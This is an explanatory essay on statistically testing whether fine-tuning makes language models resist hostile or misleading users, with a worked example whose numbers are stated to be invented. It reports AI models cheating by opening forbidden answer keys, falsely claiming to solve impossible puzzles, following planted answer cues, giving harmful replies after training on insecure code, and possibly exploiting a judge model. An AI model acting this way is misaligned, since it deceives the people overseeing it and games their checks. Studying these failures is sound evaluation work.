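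Google's Gemma 3 27B often writes increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) documented this in *Gemma Needs Help* and looked for a simple remedy. They gave the model tasks such as number puzzles with no solution, and told it up to seven times that it was wrong. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 5 or more as high.

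They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred response in each training pair and less likely to write the other. Each of their 280 pairs contained a calm and a frustrated response to the same puzzle. The average share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm responses did not help.

The test collected 4,000 responses from each model, but many of them share a prompt. Of these, 800 came from 20 real user requests, with 40 responses each. If half of the variance lay between requests, those 800 responses would be about as informative as single responses to 39 different requests. Another 2,800 responses were to number puzzles, and the paper doesn't report how many different puzzles there were. At least one puzzle, making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100, appears in both the test examples and the training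 examples, so part of the drop in frustration may come from familiar puzzles. The better evidence for a general change is that frustration also fell on everyday requests and factual questions, which the training pairs did not contain.

The judge had to find the most negative quote in each response and rate it. Only explicitly emotional language counted, not repeated failed attempts, so the score measures wording. To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate 260 responses with the same instructions, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of the judge's. This agreement shows only that another model applies the instructions similarly.

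The published examples contain apparent errors in both directions. One of the calm training responses scored 0, which should mean no negative emotion, although it included "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Another model's reply about text settings scored 5, apparently because it contained the phrase "unbearable text mode". The missed apology matters more because the researchers used the same scale to choose the training pairs. If the judge often overlooks apologies like this one, the training may have taught the model to write them.

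Soligo and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had changed more than the model's wording. The fine-tuned model did as well as before on maths, science and reasoning benchmarks, so it had not simply learned to give up on hard problems. When both versions processed the same frustrated conversations, signals of negative emotion in the model's internal activations peaked at about 0.5 standard deviations above normal after fine-tuning, compared with 1.5 before. Training only the model's last 20 layers, where one might expect a superficial change in wording, did not reduce frustration.

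But none of these checks measured whether the calmer model handles impossible puzzles better. The calm training response quoted above proposed a solution that used a number the puzzle didn't provide. A developer who wants the model to admit that a puzzle has no solution would have to score that separately.

A later study of the same model gives another reason not to infer behaviour from wording. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma opportunities to break rules after a series of rejections. Their judge's frustration score for the preceding reply did not predict whether the model would misbehave. Two measures of its internal activations did, although this came from a secondary analysis.

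### Giving both models the same conversation

In a long conversation, each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one. By the eighth turn, a calm model and a distressed one are responding to different text, even if the user's messages are identical. When Soligo and colleagues replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a placeholder, about 14% of its responses to puzzles showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when those replies were left in.

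The fine-tuned model's calm also depended partly on its own earlier replies. When the researchers made it continue from very frustrated text, 38% of its continuations still scored high for frustration. Users would benefit from the fine-tuning anyway, because the model rarely gets into that state. But a test in which each model builds its own conversation can't show whether a model responds better to a given situation or avoids it.

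Jhaveri and colleagues separated the two by having the original model write conversations in which a user rejected seven of its answers. They then gave these conversations, token for token, to both the original and the fine-tuned models. Each conversation ended with a chance to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim or quitting.

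One of the fine-tuned models was trained on 6,000 of Gemma's correct solutions to school maths problems, written in a neutral tone, and 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a mistake. Over 72 scenarios with three responses each, the misbehaviour rate was 64.7% for the original model and 48.4% for this one, a drop of 16.3 percentage points (95% interval 12.5 to 20.4).

Because the text was identical up to the final reply, the fine-tuned model's own earlier replies can't explain this drop. Judge errors could still affect the comparison, since the final replies differ. The shared conversations also contain text that the fine-tuned model would seldom write itself, so the drop in ordinary use could be larger or smaller.

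The researchers ran the same comparison on conversations in which the user gave neutral replies instead of rejections. Their reported differences imply these rates:

| | After seven neutral replies | After seven rejections | Increase due to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2% | 64.7% | 15.5 points |
| Fine-tuned model | about 31% | 48.4% | about 17.5 points |

The fine-tuned model misbehaved less in both conditions, but rejection raised its misbehaviour rate by about as much as before. The training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in general without making it more resistant to rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues point this out, and note that they added the comparison with neutral conversations after the main analysis. Without that comparison, a developer could easily have attributed the whole 16.3-point improvement to greater resistance to rejection.

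Two other fine-tuned models did reduce the effect of rejection, by 12.5 and 18.7 points, but both became worse at correcting errors. The one with the larger reduction was trained on invented documents that presented failure as a normal part of long projects. It misbehaved 39.1 points less often than the original, but its success rate at repairing faulty calculations fell by 22.7 points.

The researchers checked the judges of misbehaviour against a stronger model and acknowledge that they still need to compare them with people. But some of the misbehaviour, such as opening an answer key, needs little interpretation because it can be confirmed from a log. Opening an answer key accounted for almost all of the increase in the original model's misbehaviour after rejection.

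Their interval probably isn't a problem either, although they don't specify whether they clustered responses by scenario when calculating it. Even at twice the width, it would run from about 8 to 24 points. They also used three seeds to train the models on narrated solutions, but each of the two models that reduced the effect of rejection came from a single training run.

### Two hundred questions or eight prompts

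He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared methods for removing an unwanted behaviour and tested whether it returned after further training. They first trained the models to misbehave, so the baseline failure rates are high by design. Their method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning to train a model both to respond well from scratch and to recover when a response starts badly.

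In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to follow cues that named a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The test contained 200 new questions, each with and without a cue. A program read the final letter of each answer, so the main measure needed no judge model. The two versions of each question form a pair, so the test has 200 independent units rather than 400.

The researchers took the questions the model answered correctly without the cue and measured how often it switched to the planted answer when it saw the cue. PEARL reduced this exploit rate from 70.3% to 2.0% on average over three training runs. The rate had been 26.1% before the model learned to follow the cues.

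The denominator of this rate is the number of questions the model answered correctly without a cue, which was about 91 of 200 for the misbehaving model and about 117 for the repaired one. Accuracy with the cue is always measured on all 200 questions. It rose from 14.0% to 55.4%, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of denominator.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left an exploit rate of 5.9%, or about seven questions, compared with about two for PEARL. The standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.7 points measure variation between training runs on the same questions, not how much the results would vary on another 200 questions. In a single pair of runs, a five-question difference would give an exact McNemar p-value of 0.06 even if PEARL did no worse on any question. Repeating the training makes the ranking more convincing, but only for these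 questions.

He et al. reported accuracy alongside the exploit rate, which revealed a false success with the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Gradient ascent, which trains a model away from its bad examples, had the lowest exploit rate of any method, at 0.6%, but the model correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions that contained a cue. He et al. note that gradient ascent damages the coherence of responses, so the model probably avoided the planted answer because it often failed to give a usable one.

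In their other main experiment, the researchers tried to repair a GPT-OSS-20B model that gave harmful responses to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They collected 100 responses to each of eight prompts. The misbehaviour rate was 29.5% before the repair, 3.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 1.0% after a short round of supervised training followed by PEARL. Because responses to the same prompt form a cluster, the 800 responses amount to eight independent units.

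If the rate fell on all eight prompts, a sign test, which counts each prompt once, would give a p-value of 0.008. One exception would raise it to 0.07. Eight prompts can therefore support the claim that the repair reduced misbehaviour, provided the effect was very consistent.

These results are much less useful for ranking the better methods. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had a rate of 3.15% and PEARL had 1.02%, or about 25 responses compared with 8. Most of that difference could come from one or two prompts. Without the initial supervised training, the rates were 0.25% and 0.13%, or two responses compared with one. The researchers also ran a validation on 48 more prompts, which is a better basis for claims about prompts in general.

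GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so PEARL could have taught the model to exploit this judge's mistakes. He and colleagues tested this in two ways. They had three other models judge the responses, and PEARL's misbehaviour rate was 0.5% or lower with each of them. They also trained with two other reward models while keeping GPT-4o-mini as the final judge, and the rate was no higher than 0.25%. PEARL's low rate is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's mistakes. With the same three alternative judges, the rate after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 3.8% to 12.1%, so that figure depends heavily on the judge.

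### Test cases chosen because the model failed

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) mainly studied how persuasion affects models' answers, and they describe their fine-tuning experiment as exploratory. They asked yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then sent the model up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they used a separate prompt to get a plain yes or no, and a program read the answer from the probabilities of the model's first word. This avoids the errors of a judge model. It also detects when a model objects to the argument in its reply but changes its answer anyway.

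For each of six models, the researchers selected 500 "vulnerable" cases, in which the model had first answered correctly and then changed its answer under persuasion. They used 400 for training and 100 for testing. Their robustness score is 100% minus the share of cases in which the model moves from a correct answer to a wrong one:

| Model | Original | With an instruction to resist persuasion | Fine-tuned |
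|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Some of the improvement could be regression to the mean, because the researchers chose cases the model had already failed. Baseline robustness is above zero because a case qualified if the model failed under any one of the study's persuasion conditions, while the score averages over them. The researchers don't say in the main text whether they measured the baseline again on the 100 test cases or reused their earlier results.

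The bias is probably small in either case. The study tested 28 conditions by combining four types of appeal with seven strategy settings. A case with a 40% chance of failing in each condition would almost certainly fail at least once, so luck would have very little effect on whether it was selected. The Llama models provide further evidence, because they barely improved even though their test cases went through the same selection. If selection alone produced large gains, these models should have shown them too, unless fine-tuning happened to make them worse by a similar amount.

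The paper gives no intervals for these scores. If we treat the 100 cases as independent and ignore the pairing, GPT-4o-mini's improvement of 38.5 points has a rough interval of 29 to 48. Qwen 2.5 7B's 2.2-point improvement and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's 3.6-point advantage over the untrained model with an instruction to keep its correct answers are both well within sampling error. Including that instruction was a good decision because it shows that most of the benefit for GPT-4o-mini was available without any training.

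A bigger concern is that a model counts as robust on any case it gets wrong from the start. A case counts against the model only if the model first answers correctly and then abandons that answer, but the denominator includes every case. The original models had answered all the selected cases correctly, so fine-tuning could raise the score by making them less accurate.

After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B answered 91.9% of questions correctly before anyone tried to persuade it. If this figure refers to the same test cases, initial mistakes could explain at most 8 points of the 44-point improvement. In a version of the test that also asked for the model's confidence, robustness rose from 27.2% to 51.2%, but initial accuracy was only 79.1%, so initial mistakes could explain up to 21 of those 24 points.

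All the persuasive messages argued for wrong answers, so the results support the claim that some fine-tuned models resist this kind of misinformation, but they don't show whether those models would still accept a valid correction. Each model also had its own set of vulnerable cases, so the fine-tuned scores are not a fair ranking of the six models.

### Many configurations and human ratings

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) faced a different selection problem in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They compared 36 ways of using a version of Llama 2 13B to generate counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge or calm toxic messages. Some involved fine-tuning on existing counterspeech or Reddit conversations, and others added information about the conversation or the user.

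With 35 alternatives each tested against a baseline at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 83% if the tests were independent. Cima and colleagues pre-registered their human evaluation, recording their plans in advance. This makes it harder to choose the most flattering analysis after seeing the results.

The researchers also calculated automatic scores, but relied on people to judge qualities such as persuasiveness. Raters found replies more persuasive with some simple approaches that combined the conversation with the user's earlier comments, but judged replies worse with several other strategies. The researchers conclude that the known weaknesses of automatic scores also apply to this kind of text.

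Even a modest test can detect severe damage from fine-tuning. If 116 of 128 test messages produce a failure only after fine-tuning and none produce one only before it, the exact McNemar p-value is 2/2¹¹⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Far fewer cases can be enough if the effect is consistent. In one of the tests by Jhaveri and colleagues, rejection increased the original model's frustration in all 12 scenarios, giving a p-value of 0.0005, or 0.002 after correction for four tests. P-values this small rule out chance but not judge error.

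### The four before-and-after comparisons

The table covers the four studies that report a failure rate before and after fine-tuning. The study by He and colleagues has two rows because its tests differ so much in the number of independent prompts.

| Study and aim | Prompts and responses | Scoring | Training runs | Reported change | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues: document distress and find a simple remedy | 4,000 responses, including 40 to each of 20 user requests | Claude Sonnet 4; GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses | One for the main result | 35% to 0.3%; no interval with this figure | Whether the model handles impossible tasks better |
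| Jhaveri and colleagues: test whether training changes more than tone | 72 scenarios, three responses each | Judge models, checked against a stronger model | Three | 64.7% to 48.4%, a drop of 16.3 points (12.5 to 20.4) | Whether people would agree with the judges |
| He and colleagues, misleading cues: compare ways to remove a behaviour | 200 questions, with and without a cue | Final letter of the answer, no judge | Three | 70.3% to 2.0%; standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs | How the methods would rank on other questions |
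| He and colleagues, open-ended prompts: the same aim without a specific trigger | Eight prompts, 100 responses each | GPT-4o-mini, checked with three other models | No variation between runs given with the main result | 29.5% to 1.0%; no interval with this figure | How large the drop would be on other prompts |
| Huang and colleagues: study persuasion and explore fine-tuning as a defence | 100 cases per model, several kinds of persuasion | Yes or no from the model's probabilities, no judge | One reported per model | 39.9% to 1.4% for GPT-4o-mini, little change for three of the six models; no intervals | Whether the model still accepts valid corrections |

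## A procedure for planning, analysing and reporting the comparison

Most of the gaps in those published studies concern decisions that a developer can make before training starts. Suppose the developer in the running example wants to repeat the comparison with a larger budget. The original 50 prompts can serve as a pilot test. The developer is continuing only because those prompts gave a good result, so the new comparison needs new ones.

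### Before training

The developer starts by writing down the claim. "This checkpoint gives in less often" requires one training run, while "this method makes models harder to mislead" requires several. The developer also has to state whether the claim covers only the test prompts or a wider class of prompts. NIST points out that the right formula for uncertainty depends on this choice, so no single formula suits every evaluation.

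Next, the developer decides that a drop of less than 10 points would not justify replacing the model. In the pilot, 34% of the pairs were discordant, so a test with a perfect judge would need about 265 prompts to detect a 10-point drop with 80% power. But if the judge's J is 0.80, a true drop of 10 points will appear as 8 on average, and detecting that would take about 410 prompts. The developer settles on 400 prompts, each describing a different situation.

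The plan also names one main analysis, with one metric, one judge prompt, one interval method and one rule for choosing the checkpoint. The developer can run other analyses but should label them exploratory. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main tests for multiple comparisons and reports the remaining p-values uncorrected, as exploratory results.

*Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends preregistration, including approval of draft reports before testing begins. A developer can do something similar by writing the results paragraph in advance with blanks for the numbers. If the planned data can't fill a blank, the plan is missing a measurement.

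### Scoring the baseline twice

The developer should run the baseline model on the test prompts twice. The model is the same both times, so the true drop is zero, and any measured drop comes from random variation in the responses or the judge's verdicts, or from a change in the test setup.

The two rates may be almost equal by luck, so it is more informative to count the prompts on which the verdict changed. If the verdict changed on D of n prompts, a drop that arises from nothing has a typical size of

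√D / n

Suppose half of the baseline's variance comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. Two runs on 50 prompts would then disagree on 11 or 12 of them, and about 95% of the measured differences would be smaller than 13 points in either direction. With 400 prompts, the runs would disagree on about 92, and that 13-point limit would fall to a little under 5 points.

A difference far beyond this limit means that something else has changed. NAAIMES warns that a provider may change how it runs a model, which can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. If the developer tested the baseline in spring and the fine-tuned model in autumn, any such change would look like an effect of fine-tuning. The developer should therefore do one of the baseline runs at the same time as the fine-tuned model's, on the same system. The plan should name that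 run for the main comparison, because otherwise the developer could later pick whichever run made the baseline look worse.

Repeating the baseline can't show whether the judge treats the fine-tuned model's style differently, because both runs have the baseline's style. They also use the same prompts, so the developer still needs the paired interval to make a claim about other prompts.

### Fine-tuning on neutral data

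The developer can train a second copy of the baseline on neutral data to separate the effect of the intended lesson from other effects of fine-tuning, such as a new tone. This copy works like a placebo in a drug trial. The neutral data should match the original fine-tuning data in number of examples, format and calm style, and the training settings should be identical. But the neutral examples should contain only customers who ask ordinary questions and don't mislead or insult the assistant.

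The drop then splits into two parts:

baseline − fine-tuned = (baseline − neutral) + (neutral − fine-tuned)

If the baseline model fails on 36% of prompts, the model given neutral training on 26%, and the model taught the intended lesson on 18%, then 10 points of the 18-point drop would have appeared without the lesson. Neutral training can also make a model worse. Fraser and colleagues found that training on harmless questions and answers made two open models fulfil more harmful requests. In such a case, the lesson's benefit is larger than the drop from the baseline.

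The neutral model also helps to expose judge errors. Both trained models have picked up the same style, so a judge that reacts to that style should make similar mistakes on both, and much of the error cancels in the comparison. The error does not cancel if the judge reacts to something that only the intended lesson teaches. For example, training on ordinary questions should not teach a model the firm opening disagreement that misled the judge in the earlier example.

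If the scores of repeated training runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance in training alone. A claim about what the lesson contributes therefore needs several runs of each kind. A developer who only wants to decide whether to release a checkpoint can skip the neutral model, since users benefit from an improvement whatever caused it.

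### Freezing the judge and mixing the responses

The developer should use the same judge model, prompt and settings throughout. If the judge runs on a provider's servers, the developer should request a specific version, because a general product name may later refer to a different model.

Even a fixed version of the judge can behave differently if the provider changes how it runs. The developer should therefore collect all the responses first, remove the model names, shuffle the responses and have the judge read them one at a time. Suppose an update lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 halfway through. If the judge had read all the baseline's responses first, the fine-tuned model's measured rate would be about 3 points lower even if both models had a true rate of 32.5%. In random order, the update affects both models about equally and only makes a real difference harder to detect.

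If the developer has to replace the judge, the new one should label all the stored responses again, including the baseline's. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, with versions, providers and settings. With these logs, the developer can repeat the judging without generating new responses. Judging the responses in random order doesn't help if the judge is more lenient towards the fine-tuned model's style, because the judge will be just as lenient in any order.

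### The order of the analysis

The developer first calculates the paired interval from the raw verdicts. If this interval includes zero, correcting for equal judge errors won't strengthen the evidence.

The next step is to correct the drop with human labels from both models, even if the judge's agreement with humans is high. In simulations by Arawjo, statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Some of the risk remained with yes-or-no labels and Cohen's kappa, a common agreement measure. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if this value is below 0.2. His software requires at least 15 human labels to correct scores.

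The developer then calculates how far the judge's sensitivity would have to fall to account for the whole drop, and checks whether the human labels rule out a fall that large.

### Side effects and non-inferiority margins

A model that refuses every request will never give in to a hostile user, so the developer also needs to test whether the fine-tuned model still answers ordinary requests, writes coherently and accepts valid corrections.

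A non-significant difference does not show that these abilities are intact. Suppose the developer tries 50 ordinary requests, and the fine-tuned model refuses two that the original model answered and answers one that the original refused. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, but the 95% Bonett–Price interval runs from a 6.5-point fall in the refusal rate to a 10.3-point rise, so 50 requests are too few to rule out a serious problem.

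Medical researchers deal with this by setting a non-inferiority margin before the trial, the largest deterioration they will accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the 50 requests above don't rule out an unacceptable worsening in refusals. If 5% of pairs are discordant and the true refusal rate hasn't changed, about 160 requests give an 80% chance of passing.

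The margin depends on how common each situation is. If a third of conversations contain a misleading or hostile message, a 10-point drop in failures on that third prevents about 3.3 failures per 100 conversations. A 5-point rise in refusals on the other two-thirds would add about 3.3 needless refusals, so if both mistakes are equally bad, the developer can justify a margin of at most 5 points. If only 2% of conversations contain such a message, the maximum falls to about 0.2 points.

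Judge mistakes make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. With a J of 0.80 for both models, a true 6-point rise in refusals would appear on average as 4.8 points, just inside the margin. People should label these responses where possible, since a refusal usually takes only a few seconds to recognise.

### The running example with a larger budget

All the results in this example are invented. The developer runs the baseline twice, the neutral model once and the fine-tuned model once on the 400 new prompts, and the judge labels all 1,600 responses. A person labels the baseline's and the fine-tuned model's responses to 100 randomly chosen prompts, and a second person relabels 50 of those 200 responses. People also read 600 short responses from the side-effect tests. At two minutes for each main response and 20 seconds for each short one, the human labelling takes just under 12 hours.

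In the table, "fixed" means only the first model or run in the row failed, and "introduced" means only the second failed. The intervals use the Bonett–Price method.

| Comparison | Failure rates | Fixed | Introduced | Drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, early run and later run | 35.5% and 34% | 49 | 43 | 1.5 points | −3.2 to 6.2 |
| Baseline and neutral model | 34% and 30% | 64 | 48 | 4 points | −1.2 to 9.2 |
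| Neutral and fine-tuned model | 30% and 22% | 80 | 48 | 8 points | 2.5 to 13.5 |
| Baseline and fine-tuned model | 34% and 22% | 92 | 44 | 12 points | 6.3 to 17.5 |

The drop in the main comparison is smaller than the pilot's 18 points, as expected, because the pilot result was barely significant. It is still well above the roughly 5 points that repeating the baseline could produce.

On the 100 labelled prompts, human annotators marked 33 failures for the baseline and 19 for the fine-tuned model. The judge caught 29 and 16 of these, with 7 and 9 false alarms. Its sensitivity was 88% on the baseline and 84% on the fine-tuned model, and its specificity was 90% and 89%. Prediction-powered inference gives a corrected drop in failure rate of about 14.5 points, with an interval from roughly 7 to 22.

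A fall in the judge's sensitivity could account for the whole 12-point drop only if it were 0.12/0.33, or 36 points, which would put sensitivity at about 52% on the fine-tuned model. The labels make this unlikely, because the Wilson interval for 16 out of 19 is 62% to 94%. A smaller fall is still possible, which is why the corrected interval is wider than the raw one.

On 200 ordinary requests, needless refusals rise from 6 to 9, with six new refusals and three that disappear. The interval for the rise is −1.7 to 4.7 percentage points, just inside the margin. The developer also tests 100 conversations in which the user corrects a real mistake. The baseline rejects the correction in 12 and the fine-tuned model in 17, with ten new rejections and five that disappear. The interval for this rise is −3.0 to 12.8 percentage points, so the fine-tuned model may be too likely to reject valid corrections.

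### A results paragraph

The developer could publish these invented results as follows:

> We tested whether one fine-tuned checkpoint gives in to misleading or hostile users less often than the model we started from. Both models answered 400 new prompts once each, at the temperature our users get. A judge model (name, version and prompt in the appendix) read the responses in random order and labelled 136 of the baseline's responses (34%) and 88 of the fine-tuned model's (22%) as giving in, a drop of 12.0 percentage points (95% paired interval 6.3 to 17.5). By the judge's verdicts, the fine-tuned model resisted on 92 prompts where the baseline gave in, and gave in on 44 where the baseline resisted. Two runs of the unchanged baseline differed by 1.5 points. A person who did not know which model had written each response labelled both models' responses to 100 randomly chosen prompts. Combining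 these labels with the judge's verdicts gives a drop of 14.5 points (about 7 to 22), so we cannot exclude a true drop below the 10 points we had set as the smallest useful improvement. A control model trained on neutral data gave in on 30% of prompts, so about a third of the measured drop may come from fine-tuning in general. We trained each model once, so we do not know how much the results vary between training runs. Needless refusals rose by 1.5 points on 200 ordinary requests (−1.7 to 4.7), within our margin of 5. Rejections of valid corrections rose by 5 points on 100 conversations (−3.0 to 12.8), so we cannot rule out a harmful increase. We wrote the analysis plan before training and publish it with the prompts and verdicts.

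For a paper with several comparisons, Miller suggests a table that gives each difference with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. Authors should state what the error bars in a chart represent. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo observes that AI companies often draw bars of one standard error, sometimes without a label. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume that they almost always do.

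### With only 50 prompts and one judge

Some developers can't write more prompts or pay for human labels. They can still report the original result, provided they keep to sentences that the data support:

| Sentence | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| "The judge labelled 18 of the baseline's 50 responses and 9 of the fine-tuned model's 50 as thrown off." | Yes. It describes what happened in the test. |
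| "The measured rate fell by 18 points (95% interval 1.6 to 33.0)." | Yes, if the author adds that the interval assumes independent prompts and leaves out judge bias. |
| "The result justifies a larger test." | Yes. |
| "Fine-tuning halved the failure rate." | No. The interval includes drops close to zero, and nobody has checked the judge. |
| "The improvement is real, because p = 0.049." | No. One changed verdict would raise the p-value to 0.077, and the test can't detect a biased judge. |
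| "Our method makes models harder to mislead." | No. The developer trained one model. |
| "Fine-tuning had no side effects." | No. The developer did not test for any. |

The author should also say how wrong the judge would have to be to account for the measured difference. For example, the author could write, "We did not compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. If the judge missed 10% of the baseline's failures but 65% of the fine-tuned model's, and wrongly failed 10% of good responses from both, fine-tuning may have had no effect." Scoring the baseline again takes only 50 more responses, and shuffling the responses takes almost no effort.

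### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports most of this procedure but omits parts that matter for a before-and-after comparison. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report uncertainty, to choose the number of test items with a power analysis where possible, and to score every model with the same criteria and graders. It also says evaluators should check a judge model against human labels on a representative sample, and mentions prediction-powered inference as an option.

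However, the guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing tests of what models can do. It explicitly excludes red-team tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover the developer's own test of how often a model gives in. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune the test setup and keeping 20–30% for the final result. With 50 prompts, that would leave only 10 to 15 for the comparison, whereas a developer who fixes the setup in advance can use all 50.

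In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also asks evaluators to disclose the judge's version and prompt, and how far people checked its work. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. The institute suggests that another model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap.

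That conclusion is right for 87 correct answers, but checking whether the intervals overlap is the wrong test when both models answer the same questions. A model with 91 correct answers would also have an overlapping interval. If it got every question right that the first model did, plus eight more, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.008.

The US and UK institutes take a similar general position. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agreed that uncertainty estimates are critical and that evaluators should check the quality of their results even when resources are limited, but they had not agreed on what evaluators should prioritise.

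### Whether exploratory work needs all this

A researcher with 20 ideas for training data could reasonably object that this procedure takes more work than the training. Most of the ideas will fail, and 12 hours of labelling for each would mean testing far fewer of them. The French institute's advice on limited resources, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), partly supports this objection. The advice is to work out which results would change the next decision, then start with light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

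A light test can be lenient if it is only used to choose what to test next. Suppose 4 of the 20 ideas produce a true drop of 18 points and the other 16 do nothing. The researcher tries each on 50 prompts and keeps every idea with a measured drop of at least 10 points. If 34% of pairs are discordant and the judge is accurate, about 87% of the useful ideas and 14% of the useless ones will pass. On average, that leaves three or four useful ideas and about two useless ones. Requiring a significant result on the exact test would remove nearly all the useless ideas, but also about half of the useful ones.

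The researcher can then run the full procedure with new prompts on the five or six remaining ideas, and publish those results instead of the drops measured in the light test. A biased judge could let the same kind of useless idea through every time, so it is worth reading about ten responses from each model before testing an idea further.
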